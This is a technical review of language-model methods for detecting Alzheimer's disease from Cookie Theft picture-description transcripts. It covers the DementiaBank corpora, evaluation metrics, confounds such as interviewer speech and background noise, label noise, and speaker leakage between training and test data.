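# Detecting Alzheimer's disease from picture-description transcripts with language models: reliability with little training data and unfamiliar patients

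## The picture-description test, the recordings and the models

Alzheimer's disease (AD) is a brain disease that slowly destroys memory and other mental abilities. It is the most common cause of dementia, a decline severe enough to end independent living. Memory usually suffers most, but language changes too, sometimes before anything else, so researchers have tried to detect AD from short samples of speech. Typically, a person describes a drawing aloud, a typist or speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a computer program classifies the transcript as AD or control. Controls are participants whom the researchers judged cognitively healthy. In recent work the program is usually a language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of language from very large amounts of text.

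The picture-description test is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Spinal fluid analysis and brain imaging are invasive or expensive, and more than half of American adults with AD or a related dementia have no diagnosis, according to *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2026). Describing a picture takes a minute or two, and a program that analyzed the description accurately could help decide who should see a specialist.

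Such a program is hard to build and to judge because labelled transcripts number in the hundreds and most published scores come from one American corpus, a collection recorded under one protocol in the 1980s. A good score on those speakers may not hold for patients elsewhere. Most of the models in the published tests are also old, such as Google's BERT from 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family from 2024. Their scores are no guide to the limits of the much stronger systems of late 2026.

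### The Cookie Theft task

The drawing comes from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a set of tests for language disorders. It shows a kitchen where a boy on a tipping stool takes cookies from a jar, a girl reaches up for one, and their mother dries dishes without noticing that the sink is overflowing. *DementiaBank* (Lanzi, Saylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the current protocol, in which the examiner says, "Please tell me everything you see going on in this picture," and then speaks as little as possible.

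Because everyone describes the same scene, researchers know what there was to mention. They can count "semantic units", the separate pieces of information in a description, such as the stool, its tipping or the water on the floor. Lanzi and colleagues review several small studies that counted them. Ahmed and colleagues compared 18 people with AD, confirmed by pathology, with 18 healthy people, and found that the patients mentioned fewer semantic units, both in total and per unit of time. Cuetos and colleagues studied 19 people who carried a gene mutation that always leads to AD but did not yet have dementia. These carriers also mentioned less of the picture than 21 relatives without the mutation.

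How people speak also changes in AD. *Talk2Me* summarises a study of 121 older adults in which De Lira and colleagues found more trouble finding words, revisions and repetitions in AD. Speakers may also use pronouns where a listener needs a noun. Pauses lengthen or multiply. In a 2022 study, Lofgren and Hinzen found more empty pauses in mild and moderate AD. Their data are available in TalkBank's *Episodicity Derived Corpus*.

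Two invented descriptions illustrate the contrast. A healthy speaker might say, "A boy is up on a stool that's about to go over, and he's passing a cookie down to his sister. Their mother is drying a plate and hasn't noticed that the sink is running over." A speaker with AD might say, "Well, there's a boy, and he's, uh, he's getting something up there. And she wants it. And the other one, she's doing the, the things. There's water." The speaker with AD doesn't mention the cookies, the stool or the sink, uses "she" for two different people, says "things" instead of "dishes", and breaks off a phrase and restarts it. A long pause before "the things" would be audible on the recording but would appear in the transcript only if the transcriber marked it.

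Real patients and healthy speakers overlap far more than that. *Enriching Neural Models with Targeted Features for Dementia Detection* (Di Palo and Parde, 2019) includes two descriptions that the paper's neural network misclassified. The patient's description is orderly and complete down to the moving curtains, while the healthy control's is full of "uh" and "oh" and includes a guess that the mother might be on drugs.

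*Design of an artificial intelligence model to screen spontaneous speech* (Madden, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists the most common words in 187 AD transcripts and 150 control transcripts. "Uh" occurs 430 times in the AD transcripts and 345 times in the others, which is 2.3 times per transcript in both groups. "Um" is rarer in the AD transcripts. "Mother" distinguishes the groups better, with about 0.7 uses per AD transcript and 1.2 per control transcript, and "overflowing" and "curtain" are among the fifty most common words only in the control transcripts. No single word is enough to identify AD, so a classifier has to combine many weak signs from a text of perhaps a hundred words.

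### The recordings

Most of the data is in DementiaBank, part of TalkBank, a project Brian MacWhinney founded for sharing recorded and transcribed speech. The most heavily used part of DementiaBank is the Pitt corpus. TalkBank lists 104 controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 people with an unknown diagnosis, all tested once a year in a study at the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine. *Beyond Individual Features* reports that participants had to be over 44, with at least seven years of schooling and an initial score of 10 or more on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE). The MMSE is a short 30-point test on which healthy people usually score in the high twenties. *Speech silence character as a diagnostic biomarker of early cognitive decline* dates the recordings from July 1983 to April 1988. Pitt also holds story-recall, word-fluency and sentence tasks, but only from the dementia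 group, so a classifier can compare patients with controls only on the Cookie Theft task.

Pitt has nearly twice as many Cookie Theft transcripts as speakers because many people came back in later years. Its dementia group is also about seven years older on average than its control group. ADReSS, a public competition held in 2020, dealt with both problems by taking one recording per person from Pitt and matching the groups by age and sex. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2020) reports that the AD and control groups have the same number of men and the same number of women in every five-year age band. Entrants received the sound files and careful hand-made transcripts.

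A year later, ADReSSo (the final "o" stands for "only") gave entrants speech without transcripts, so those who wanted text had to run a speech recogniser. In *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021) again used Cookie Theft recordings. They estimated each person's probability of belonging to the AD group from age and sex alone, then matched people with similar probabilities, a method called propensity score matching. They announced 242 recordings, but Taherinezhad and colleagues counted 237 in the released files. ADReSS and ADReSSo speakers also appear in the full Pitt corpus, so Pitt is not an independent test for a model trained on either dataset.

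Maximillian Lu of Greenwich High School collected most of the Lu corpus in local senior and memory-care facilities, according to TalkBank's *DementiaBank English Lu Corpus*. The head of nursing supplied the diagnosis on file, or the family did if Lu had contacted the person directly.

Delaware is newer and still growing. Its participants have either normal cognition or mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that does not prevent independent living and only sometimes progresses to dementia. They describe the Cookie Theft picture, tell stories from two other pictures, retell Cinderella, explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and talk about their home town. Lanzi and colleagues added the other tasks because Cookie Theft descriptions are short and findings from them may not carry over to ordinary talk.

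The Carolinas Conversations Collection (CCC) contains everyday conversations with speakers aged 65 or older. Those in one cohort have chronic physical conditions and gave two interviews each. Those in the other have cognitive impairment, mostly dementia of the Alzheimer's type, and gave between one and ten interviews each to researchers and student visitors.

| Corpus | Size | AD and control counts | Task | Years and language | Basis of diagnosis | Source of counts |
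|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, Cookie Theft part | 552 transcripts, 292 people | 309 dementia and 243 control transcripts | Cookie Theft | 1983–1988, English | History of decline, neuropsychological and mental-status tests | *Beyond Individual Features* |
| ADReSS | 156 people: 108 training, 48 test | Training 54 and 54; test 24 and 24 | Cookie Theft, hand-made transcripts | Subset of Pitt | As in Pitt | Luz and colleagues (2020) |
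| ADReSSo | 237 people: 166 training, 71 test | Training 87 and 79; test 35 and 36 | Cookie Theft, sound only | Subset of Pitt | Neurologists or certified cognitive specialists | Taherinezhad and colleagues |
| Lu | 54 people | 16 AD, 27 controls, 11 other diagnoses | Cookie Theft | Undated, English | Care-facility files or family | Madden and colleagues |
| Delaware | 483 people so far | No AD group: 184 MCI, 299 controls | Cookie Theft and five other speaking tasks | 2020s, ongoing, English | Neuropsychologist, using published MCI criteria | TalkBank's *DementiaBank English Protocol -- Delaware Corpus* |
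| CCC | No head counts on its website | Two cohorts, one with cognitive impairment | Conversational interviews | Undated, English | Not stated | Carolinas Conversations Collection |

Sources disagree on how many controls the Lu corpus contains. Madden and colleagues found 27, but the index page of TalkBank's *DementiaBank* lists 16 controls and 26 people with dementia, nearly the reverse. Anyone who uses the corpus should count the labels in the files before interpreting a published score.

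### How a transcript becomes a prediction

Word-count systems are the oldest and simplest kind. The program turns each transcript into a list of numbers, then learns a weight for each number. The usual recipe is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, the value of a word in one transcript is

count of the word in that transcript × log(N / n),

where N is the number of transcripts in the training data and n is the number that contain the word. "Cookie" turns up in almost every description, so its logarithm is close to zero and it contributes little. "Curtain" is rarer and contributes more. Madden and colleagues turned every transcript into a list of 10,000 such values and fed the list to logistic regression. That method multiplies each value by its learned weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of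 AD, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The numbers need not be word counts. For their ADReSS baseline, Luz and colleagues (2020) used 34 measures of each transcript, among them the number of utterances, the share of each part of speech and the ratio of different words to total words.

A word-count system ignores word order and starts with no information about English. Small language models such as BERT improve on both points. BERT has roughly 110 million weights, which Google set by training it to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. It splits a transcript into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each one, a list of numbers that depends on both the token and the words around it. To build a classifier, researchers add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole network, which means training it further on labelled transcripts. After each batch of transcripts, the training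 procedure compares the predicted probabilities with the diagnoses and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

The output layer needs a single summary of the transcript, and *Explicit Knowledge-Guided In-Context Learning for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (Su, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to get it. One BERT classifier used only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. The other used max pooling, which takes the largest value that any token in the transcript produced at each position in the vectors.

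Large language models (LLMs) have billions of weights and can follow written instructions, which allows a third approach that needs no further training. The researcher gives the model a prompt that explains the task, includes the transcript and asks for a label. Madden and colleagues did this with BioMixtral, an LLM for biomedical text. Their prompt described the Cookie Theft scene, asked the model to predict whether the speaker had AD, and ended by saying that the task was critical and needed accuracy. Adding such a note seems to raise scores by a few points. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot. If the prompt includes labelled transcripts, called demonstrations, the method is called in-context learning. The demonstrations influence the answer but don't change the model's weights.

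Picture descriptions are hard to use as demonstrations. LLMs are good at identifying a text's topic, but every transcript here describes the same kitchen scene. Su, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Plain Demos* that this makes the link between text and label weak and ambiguous, and that demonstrations that only resemble the new transcript add little. Taherinezhad and colleagues compared several ways of choosing demonstrations, always with equal numbers from each class. One method chose the transcripts closest to the average of their own class.

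The fourth kind of system is a fine-tuned LLM. Training billions of weights on a hundred transcripts would take a lot of computation, and the model could memorise the transcripts. Most researchers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the narrow dimension they share. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

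Researchers then choose what the tuned LLM should output. Taherinezhad and colleagues trained some models to continue the prompt with the word "AD" or "Healthy", so these models classify by predicting the next word. To others they added a classification head, a small layer that produces a score for each class directly, much as with BERT. The choice matters a good deal for some models. With MedAlpaca 7B, a medical LLM, the next-word method practically failed, while the classification head worked.

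### Measuring the result

Every test of a two-class system produces four counts. People with AD are true positives if the system flags them and false negatives if it doesn't. Controls are false positives if the system flags them and true negatives if it doesn't. All the usual measures are ratios calculated from these counts.

The ADReSS test set has 24 patients and 24 controls, which makes it easy to work out counts from reported percentages. Su and colleagues (2025) report 81.25% accuracy for both of their BERT classifiers, or 39 correct answers out of 48. For each classifier, the other reported percentages fit only one set of counts, and these counts differ sharply between the two. The same method works for the 34-measure baseline of Luz and colleagues (2020), which is linear and doesn't use a language model.

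| System | AD flagged | AD missed | False alarms | Controls cleared | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 language measures (2020) | 15 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 75.0% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 71.4% |
| BERT, start marker (2025) | 16 | 8 | 1 | 23 | 81.25% | 66.7% | 95.8% | 94.1% | 78.0% |
| BERT, max pooling (2025) | 19 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 81.25% | 79.2% | 83.3% | 82.6% | 80.9% |

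Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of people with AD whom the system flags. The BERT with the start marker flags 16 of 24, so it misses a third of the patients. Specificity is the share of controls whom the system clears, and the same classifier clears 23 of 24. Accuracy alone gives no reason to choose between this classifier and the BERT with max pooling, but a clinic that wants to miss as few patients as possible would choose max pooling, and one that can follow up very few people might prefer the start marker.

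Precision is the share of flagged people who have AD. With the start marker, BERT flags 17 people, 16 of them correctly. Precision depends on how common AD is in the group tested as well as on the classifier. Half of the ADReSS speakers have AD. In a group where AD is rarer, a larger share of the flagged people would be false alarms, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), so it is closer to the lower of the two. With AD as the positive class, it does not count controls correctly classified as controls. Because F1 depends on which class is treated as positive, some papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for AD and for controls. Macro-F1 can differ widely from the F1 for AD when a system performs badly on one class.

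All of these numbers depend on a threshold. Most classifiers produce a score or a probability, and the researcher picks the threshold, very often 0.5, above which a transcript is labelled "AD". Lowering it flags more patients but also more controls. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids the choice by summarising sensitivity and specificity over every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every patient scores above every control. Taherinezhad and colleagues' best system on ADReSSo was a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, which reached an AUC of 0.91.

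A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, among people to whom it assigns a 70% probability of AD, about 70% should have the disease. A classifier can have a high AUC and still produce probabilities that are far too confident, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

### What can change between one group of speakers and the next

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a classifier and the data it is later applied to, and it takes several forms in picture descriptions.

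The speakers may differ, for example in age, which averages 79 in the Lu data and 68 in the Pitt data according to Madden and colleagues. The task may change from Cookie Theft to free conversation, as in CCC, or to another picture, such as the Dog Story, which Brazilian researchers used and *Beyond surface form* (2025) analyses alongside ADReSS. Transcription may change too, since a model trained on manual transcripts may later receive speech recogniser output, which has different errors and may lack the "uh"s. The language may also differ, and *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2023) set up a competition to find signs of AD that generalise across languages.

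The same diagnosis may rest on a neurologist's examination in one corpus and a family's report in another, and the severity or kind of illness may also differ. In the ADReSS training set, patients average 17 points on the MMSE and controls 29, but people with MCI or a dementia other than AD may not differ so widely from controls. Finally, the proportion of people with AD may change. It is one half in ADReSS by design, whereas Madden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 11% among people over 65. The lower proportion alone reduces precision, even if people with and without AD speak just as they do in ADReSS.

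## Checking the data for cues that give away the diagnosis

A classifier can separate AD transcripts from control transcripts without using any sign of the disease if the data contain a confound. A confound is a feature that differs between the two groups for some other reason, such as a noisier room or a task that only the patients did. Held-out transcripts from the same corpus usually contain the same cue, so the model scores well in testing and fails only when someone applies it elsewhere. A confound in the Pitt corpus matters more than most because so many researchers use it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, counted 543 papers that cite the corpus.

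Two baselines help researchers judge a model's score. The majority-class baseline is the score of a program that gives every transcript the more common label. The cue-only baseline is the score of a classifier given only the suspect feature, such as the speaker's age. If the cue-only classifier clearly beats the majority-class baseline, any model trained on the same data could use the feature. To find out whether a particular model does, researchers remove the cue, retrain the model and compare the scores.

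### Tasks that only the patients did

The Cookie Theft part of Pitt has about 550 transcripts, yet some papers report roughly 1,290 and call them all Cookie Theft descriptions. *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?* (Jiang, Zhou and Parde, 2026) lists 1,289, of which 81% are AD. Di Palo and Parde (2019) used 1,049 AD and 243 control transcripts. The Cookie Theft set also has 243 control transcripts, but only 309 dementia transcripts. The other 740 AD transcripts almost certainly come from the word-fluency, story-recall and sentence tasks, which exist only for the dementia group, according to TalkBank.

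In such a mixture, a transcript that lists animals or retells a story always comes from a patient, so a model can label it correctly just by recognising the task. A model that did this perfectly and classified the Cookie Theft descriptions with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which is ordinary for ADReSS, would be right on all 740 extra transcripts and about 442 of the 552 descriptions. Its accuracy would be 91% and its macro-F1 0.86. Jiang and colleagues report similar scores of 0.91 and 0.87 for a fine-tuned BERT, and 0.92 and 0.89 for T5, another of Google's older language models. They present both as the best results so far on Pitt.

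The imbalance also inflates the usual measures. Always answering "AD" on these transcripts gives an accuracy of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.90. One version of Di Palo and Parde's neural network correctly classified, on average, only 1 of about 18 controls in the test set and still had an F1 of 0.92. Their best version, trained with a heavier penalty for misclassifying controls, correctly classified 11, but its F1 was only 0.93. The imbalance inflates macro-F1 less, since always answering "AD" gives only 0.45. Before fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues' Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights had an accuracy of 0.78 and a macro-F1 of 0.44, no better than always answering "AD".

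It takes a few minutes to count the transcripts by task and group and keep only those from the Cookie Theft folder. A "Pitt" dataset with many more than 310 dementia transcripts probably contains other tasks.

### The interviewer's words

When a patient falls silent, the examiner may ask, "Anything else?" The examiner's lines alone can then reveal the patient's diagnostic group.

Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, tested whether the interviewer's speech can give away the diagnosis in the ADReSSo training recordings. They transcribed the recordings with a commercial speech recogniser, separated the two speakers, and turned each one's words into vectors with BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA. A conventional classifier trained on those vectors reached 78.3% accuracy from the participant's words and 70.6%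 from the interviewer's words alone. Using the sound of the interviewer's speech instead gave 77.8%, and combining both speakers' words and sound gave 85.5%.

The interviewer-only test left out recordings with no interviewer speech. The paper reports that 158 remained, but its percentages fit only a total of 153, with 87 from patients and 66 from controls. The full training set has 87 patients and 79 controls, so the excluded recordings all seem to have come from controls. Always answering "AD" on the 153 recordings would be right 57% of the time, well below the 70.6% accuracy from the interviewer's words alone.

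Pérez-Toro and colleagues also found that the number and length of interviewer turns differed significantly between the groups. Part of that difference may reflect the patients' difficulties, but it also depends on the habits of a few examiners in Pittsburgh, and nobody knows whether they had seen the diagnosis before the test. A clinic with different examiners, or a phone app with none, would produce different prompts.

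The manual transcripts label each speaker's lines, so the interviewer's lines are easy to remove. With speech recognition, someone has to separate the speakers first. Leftover interviewer speech can be hard to notice. In the word counts that Madden and colleagues published for their Pitt training data, "action" occurs 73 times in the 150 control transcripts. It is not among the fifty most common words in the 187 AD transcripts, so it occurs at most 32 times there. People describing a kitchen rarely need that word, so it may come from the examiner's instructions.

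### Marks that transcribers add

TalkBank's manual transcripts use a notation called CHAT, which marks filled pauses, repeated words, revisions, sentences that trail off, and remarks that later analysis should leave out. These marks record real signs of AD, but they also depend on the typist's judgement, and a typist who knows the diagnosis might hear more hesitation in a patient. A clinic that uses speech recognition will not have these marks.

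To measure how much the marks help, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on Pitt and the conversations in CCC together, once with Pitt's marks and once without. Macro-F1 was 0.79 on Pitt and 0.84 on CCC with the marks, and 0.78 and 0.82 without them. They conclude that the marks carry a small, genuine signal that transfers between corpora, but the differences are no larger than the variation between their training runs, which was 0.01 to 0.03. Their Pitt data also appears to include the patients-only tasks, which could hide a larger effect.

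They then applied a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates an "AD" score from the model's internal numbers for each token. On a sample picture description, fine-tuning strengthened the signal on the marks for "uh", revisions and excluded remarks, and on words about the scene, such as "sink", "overflowing" and "stealing". So the model responds to the marks but can detect AD nearly as well from the words alone.

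Careless cleaning can also leave notation in the transcripts. Madden and colleagues' word lists include "xxx", the CHAT code for unintelligible speech, with counts of 47 for AD and 25 for controls. They also include "runnin g", evidently left over from CHAT's practice of putting a dropped "g" in brackets. It occurs 43 times in the AD transcripts and is not in the top fifty for controls. A word-count model would treat "runnin" and "running" as different words and could give "runnin" a large weight, although a dropped "g" may depend more on accent and schooling than on AD. Printing the vocabulary after cleaning, and the words with the largest weights in a simple classifier, will reveal fragments like these.

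### Background noise

Liu and colleagues found that the Pitt recordings contain cues to the diagnosis besides the participants' speech. They joined together the silences from each recording and used the first 35 seconds to fine-tune wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model. The model identified the participant's diagnostic group with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.2% using the full recordings. A model trained only on the participants' speech and tested on the interviewers' speech still reached 83.1%.

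The likely cause is a difference in background noise between the patients' recordings and the controls'. After Liu and colleagues reduced the steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and 82% on the full recordings. Accuracy was 56.7% on silences from ADReSS and 61.3% on silences from ADReSSo, both of which the organisers had already cleaned, and 57.3% on silences from a Mandarin dataset.

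In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (September 2026), Sun, Chandra and colleagues trained speech models on the raw and the cleaned versions of Pitt. The two versions gave similar scores on held-out Pitt speakers, without the 15-point gap that Liu and colleagues saw. The model trained on the raw version also did better on the Lu corpus, with a macro-F1 of 0.74, so it cannot have relied entirely on the noise in the Pittsburgh recordings. The Lu test is small, though, with 56 recordings. The two studies may have found different results because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their speech model, which may have given it more freedom to learn the noise, while Sun and colleagues kept theirs frozen and trained only about 169,000 weights on top of it.

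Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran the silence test on five other clinical speech corpora, none about AD. For dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, wav2vec features from silence gave an F1 of 0.90, against 0.87 from the full recordings. For depression, both gave 0.74. In two Parkinson's corpora, silence scored clearly lower than full recordings (0.46 against 0.74, and 0.65 against 0.75). The dysarthria corpus has only 15 speakers, so its test set had about three people. Still, the results are a good reason to run the silence test on any new corpus.

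Recording noise can reach a text-only model through speech recognition errors. If one group's recordings are noisier, the recogniser may drop or garble more of that group's words, and those errors become a cue in the text. Madden and colleagues transcribed 20 files from each group by hand and compared them with the output of OpenAI's Whisper. The share of wrong words didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.351). This is reassuring but weak evidence, because 20 files per group can miss a moderate difference, and groups with equal error rates can still have different kinds of errors. A stronger check would be to transcribe the raw and the cleaned sound with the same recogniser and train the same text classifier on each. If the raw version scores higher on Pitt but not on other speakers, the noise has probably reached the text. Manual transcripts are safer, but a noisy recording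 may still lead transcribers to mark more speech as unintelligible ("xxx").

Models that take both sound and text are still vulnerable to cues in the recordings. Sun and colleagues gave one such model, the 2025 model Kimi-Audio, the Pitt recordings and their transcripts, without any training examples. Its F1 for controls fell from 0.67 on raw sound to 0.23 on cleaned sound because it labelled far more people as having dementia. Another way to deal with such cues is to change the training. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites the silence result as a reason to use a product of experts. In the usual version of this method, a second model learns the easy cue during training, so the main model gains little by learning it too.

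### Age, sex, schooling and length

Pitt's patients are older than its controls, so age alone gives some information about the diagnosis. Based on Sun and colleagues' table of ages, a rule that labels everyone aged 70 or over as AD is right for 354 of the 552 Cookie Theft transcripts (64%), compared with 56% for always answering "AD". The same rule gets exactly 50% in ADReSS, where patients and controls are matched by age band. ADReSSo's looser matching left an age difference, and the rule gets 60% there, compared with 51% for always answering "AD".

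A transcript doesn't state the speaker's age, but older people may choose different words. Di Palo and Parde gave their network each participant's age and sex directly. Removing both changed accuracy only from 0.88 to 0.89 and AUC from 0.950 to 0.947, so the network didn't depend on them.

Women make up 61% of Pitt's AD transcripts and 63% of its control transcripts, so the speaker's sex hardly helps to guess the label. A model can still work better for one sex. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, fine-tuned BERT on the last Pitt transcript of each of 290 people. The gap between men and women in the area under the precision–recall curve, a summary of precision at every level of sensitivity, was 0.055. It was 0.068 after they balanced the data, so unequal numbers don't explain it. In one remedy, they trained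 two copies of BERT, one to predict dementia and one to predict sex, and then set to zero the weights that changed most in the second copy. This narrowed the difference in false alarms between men and women but made detection slightly worse.

Education needs its own check because the ADReSS organisers matched people only by age and sex. Schooling affects vocabulary and description length, so a model could misclassify people with less schooling as having AD. TalkBank's spreadsheet of demographic data and test results for Pitt is enough to train a baseline classifier on age, sex and years of schooling alone. Any paper that reports a score on Pitt could report this baseline next to it.

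Transcript length is harder to interpret. In the ADReSSo training data, Taherinezhad and colleagues found that patients averaged 83 words in 87 seconds, while controls averaged 114 words in 69 seconds. Based on the quartiles they report, labeling every transcript under about 70 words as AD would be right roughly 60% of the time. AD does make people say less, so a model that uses length isn't necessarily wrong. But length also depends on how long the examiner waits and how often they prompt, which can vary between clinics. Cutting transcripts to a fixed length doesn't fully remove this cue. Di Palo and Parde cut theirs to 73 words and padded shorter ones with blanks, so the network could still detect the length of every short transcript.

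| Only information the classifier gets | Data | Accuracy | Always answering "AD" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's words | ADReSSo training set | 70.6% | 57% | Pérez-Toro and colleagues |
| Interviewer's sound | ADReSSo training set | 77.8% | 57% | Pérez-Toro and colleagues |
| Silences, raw sound | Pitt | 98.9% | 51% | Liu and colleagues |
| Silences, cleaned sound | Pitt | 63.1% | 51% | Liu and colleagues |
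| Silences | ADReSSo | 61.3% | 51% | Liu and colleagues |
| Age 70 or over | Pitt, Cookie Theft part | 64% | 56% | Calculated from Sun and colleagues |
| Age 70 or over | ADReSSo | 60% | 51% | Calculated from Sun and colleagues |
| Age 70 or over | ADReSS | 50% | 50% | Calculated from Sun and colleagues |
| Fewer than about 70 words | ADReSSo training set | About 60% | 52% | Estimated from Taherinezhad and colleagues |

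### Rewriting the transcripts

Cue-only tests work only for cues that somebody has thought of, but paraphrasing the transcripts can remove others too. Paraphrasing each description with a language model removes most traces of the typist, the notation and the speaker's accent, and should preserve the content. A classifier trained on the paraphrased texts then has to rely mainly on what people said about the picture.

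*Beyond surface form* tried this on ADReSS in December 2025. Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) turned each transcript into short, medium and long summaries and a "storyboard" that lists the events scene by scene. The rewriting removed most of the grammatical differences between the groups. In the original transcripts, patients used 1.10 pronouns per noun and controls 0.60, but in the storyboards the figures were 0.14 and 0.12. A BERT classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.80 when trained on the original transcripts and between 0.67 and 0.70 when trained on the rewritten versions.

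The paper describes this change as small, but guessing on ADReSS gives about 0.5, so the classifier lost at least a third of its advantage over guessing. The drop was statistically significant for every version. Artefacts don't necessarily explain the whole loss, because rewriting also deletes real signs of AD, such as vague pronouns and restarts, and the summaries lost some of the content. The remaining score of about 0.70 is the more useful result, because it is hard to explain by notation or typing habits.

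The same test on the Portuguese Dog Story data gave the opposite result. Macro-F1 rose from 0.62 on the original transcripts to 0.66 on the storyboards, although it fell to 0.50 on short summaries. That dataset has only 23 people with AD, and even on the storyboards the classifier identified only 41% of them. Anyone who repeats the test should read a sample of the rewritten texts, because a language model might describe a speaker as confused or unsure, which would add a new cue to the diagnosis.

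### Diagnoses without biomarkers

Doctors can now look for amyloid and tau, the proteins that define AD, in spinal fluid, in blood or on brain scans. The Pittsburgh doctors of the 1980s had none of these tests. They diagnosed "probable" AD when the decline fitted the usual pattern and they found no other cause, and "possible" AD when the case was less typical. Some of the patients they diagnosed with AD must have had another disease, and some controls may have had early AD that nobody noticed.

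Pitt's "dementia" label is also broader than AD. *Predicting Early Indicators of Cognitive Decline from Verbal Utterances (2020)* counts 242 Cookie Theft transcripts from controls, 236 from people with probable AD, 21 from people with possible AD and 43 from people with MCI. About one in seven of the non-control transcripts comes from someone with MCI. According to TalkBank, the corpus also includes people with other dementias. A paper that treats the whole dementia folder as AD therefore trains its model on people with MCI and other dementias as if they had AD.

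Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and a detector identifies the true disease with accuracy t. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels, its measured accuracy is

t × (1 − e) + (1 − t) × e.

The first term counts the cases where the detector and the label are both right, and the second counts those where both are wrong and therefore agree. If, for example, 10% of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score 90%, and one that was right 90% of the time would score 82%. In the ADReSS test set of 48 people, 10% is about five wrong labels, enough to change the ranking of systems that differ by two or three answers.

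The doctors' mistakes and the model's are probably related. Someone with vascular dementia whom the doctors labelled as having AD may also describe the picture poorly, so a model will flag that person, and this will count as a correct answer. A model that predicts the Pittsburgh doctors' diagnoses can therefore score above the limit for detecting AD itself. The Cookie Theft description was part of the same battery of tests as the other assessments. If the doctors took it into account, the label depends partly on the speech that the model analyses.

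Better labels would require patients with biomarker results or a diagnosis confirmed after death. With the current Pitt data, researchers can train only on people with probable AD and controls, then report separately how many people with possible AD, MCI and other dementias the model flags.

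## Splitting the data and measuring accuracy on few transcripts

Even on clean data, a classifier's reported score can be far too high. One cause is leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training or model selection. Another is chance, because a score from a few dozen people can easily be ten points too high or too low, and high scores are more likely to be published.

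### Keeping each speaker in one part of the data

Researchers usually divide their transcripts into three sets. They train the model on the training set, compare settings on the validation set (some papers call it the development set) and score the final system on the test set. With Pitt, they have to split the data by person rather than by transcript, because the 552 Cookie Theft transcripts come from only 292 people. If a program puts a random 80% of transcripts in the training set and one of a person's three transcripts lands in the test set, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains at least one of the other two.

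This matters because most people keep the same diagnosis between visits and describe the picture in similar ways each time. In one transcript (Su and colleagues, 2026), the speaker mentions a race horse jumping through the window. A model that has seen an odd phrase like this in training can recognise the speaker and repeat the label without learning anything about AD. De la Fuente Garcia, Ritchie and Luz (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, speech and language processing approaches to monitoring Alzheimer's Disease*, therefore ask researchers to report the number of people as well as the number of samples. One Pitt study in their review reported 473 samples from 264 people, but another reported 398 samples without the number of people.

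The early scores on Pitt have this problem. When Luz and colleagues (2020) introduced ADReSS, they compared their baseline with published accuracies of 79% to 82% from transcript-based systems, and noted that the earlier studies had not fully separated speakers. The review *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026) reports that speech studies still rarely state how they kept participants apart, and that several report very high accuracy on a single corpus without mentioning any safeguard.

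Researchers can follow Madden and colleagues, who put 174 of the Pitt participants in the training set, 59 in the development set and 59 in the test set, and kept the proportions of diagnosis, sex and age (under 65 or not) similar in all three. To measure how much a score is inflated by having the same speakers in training and test data, they can copy the design of *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026), a study of depression detection. It sets aside 38 speakers and tests on half of each one's speech segments. One model trains on 5,117 segments from 151 other people. A second model trains on the same number of segments, but 714 of them are the other halves from the 38 test speakers, so speaker overlap is the main difference between the two models.

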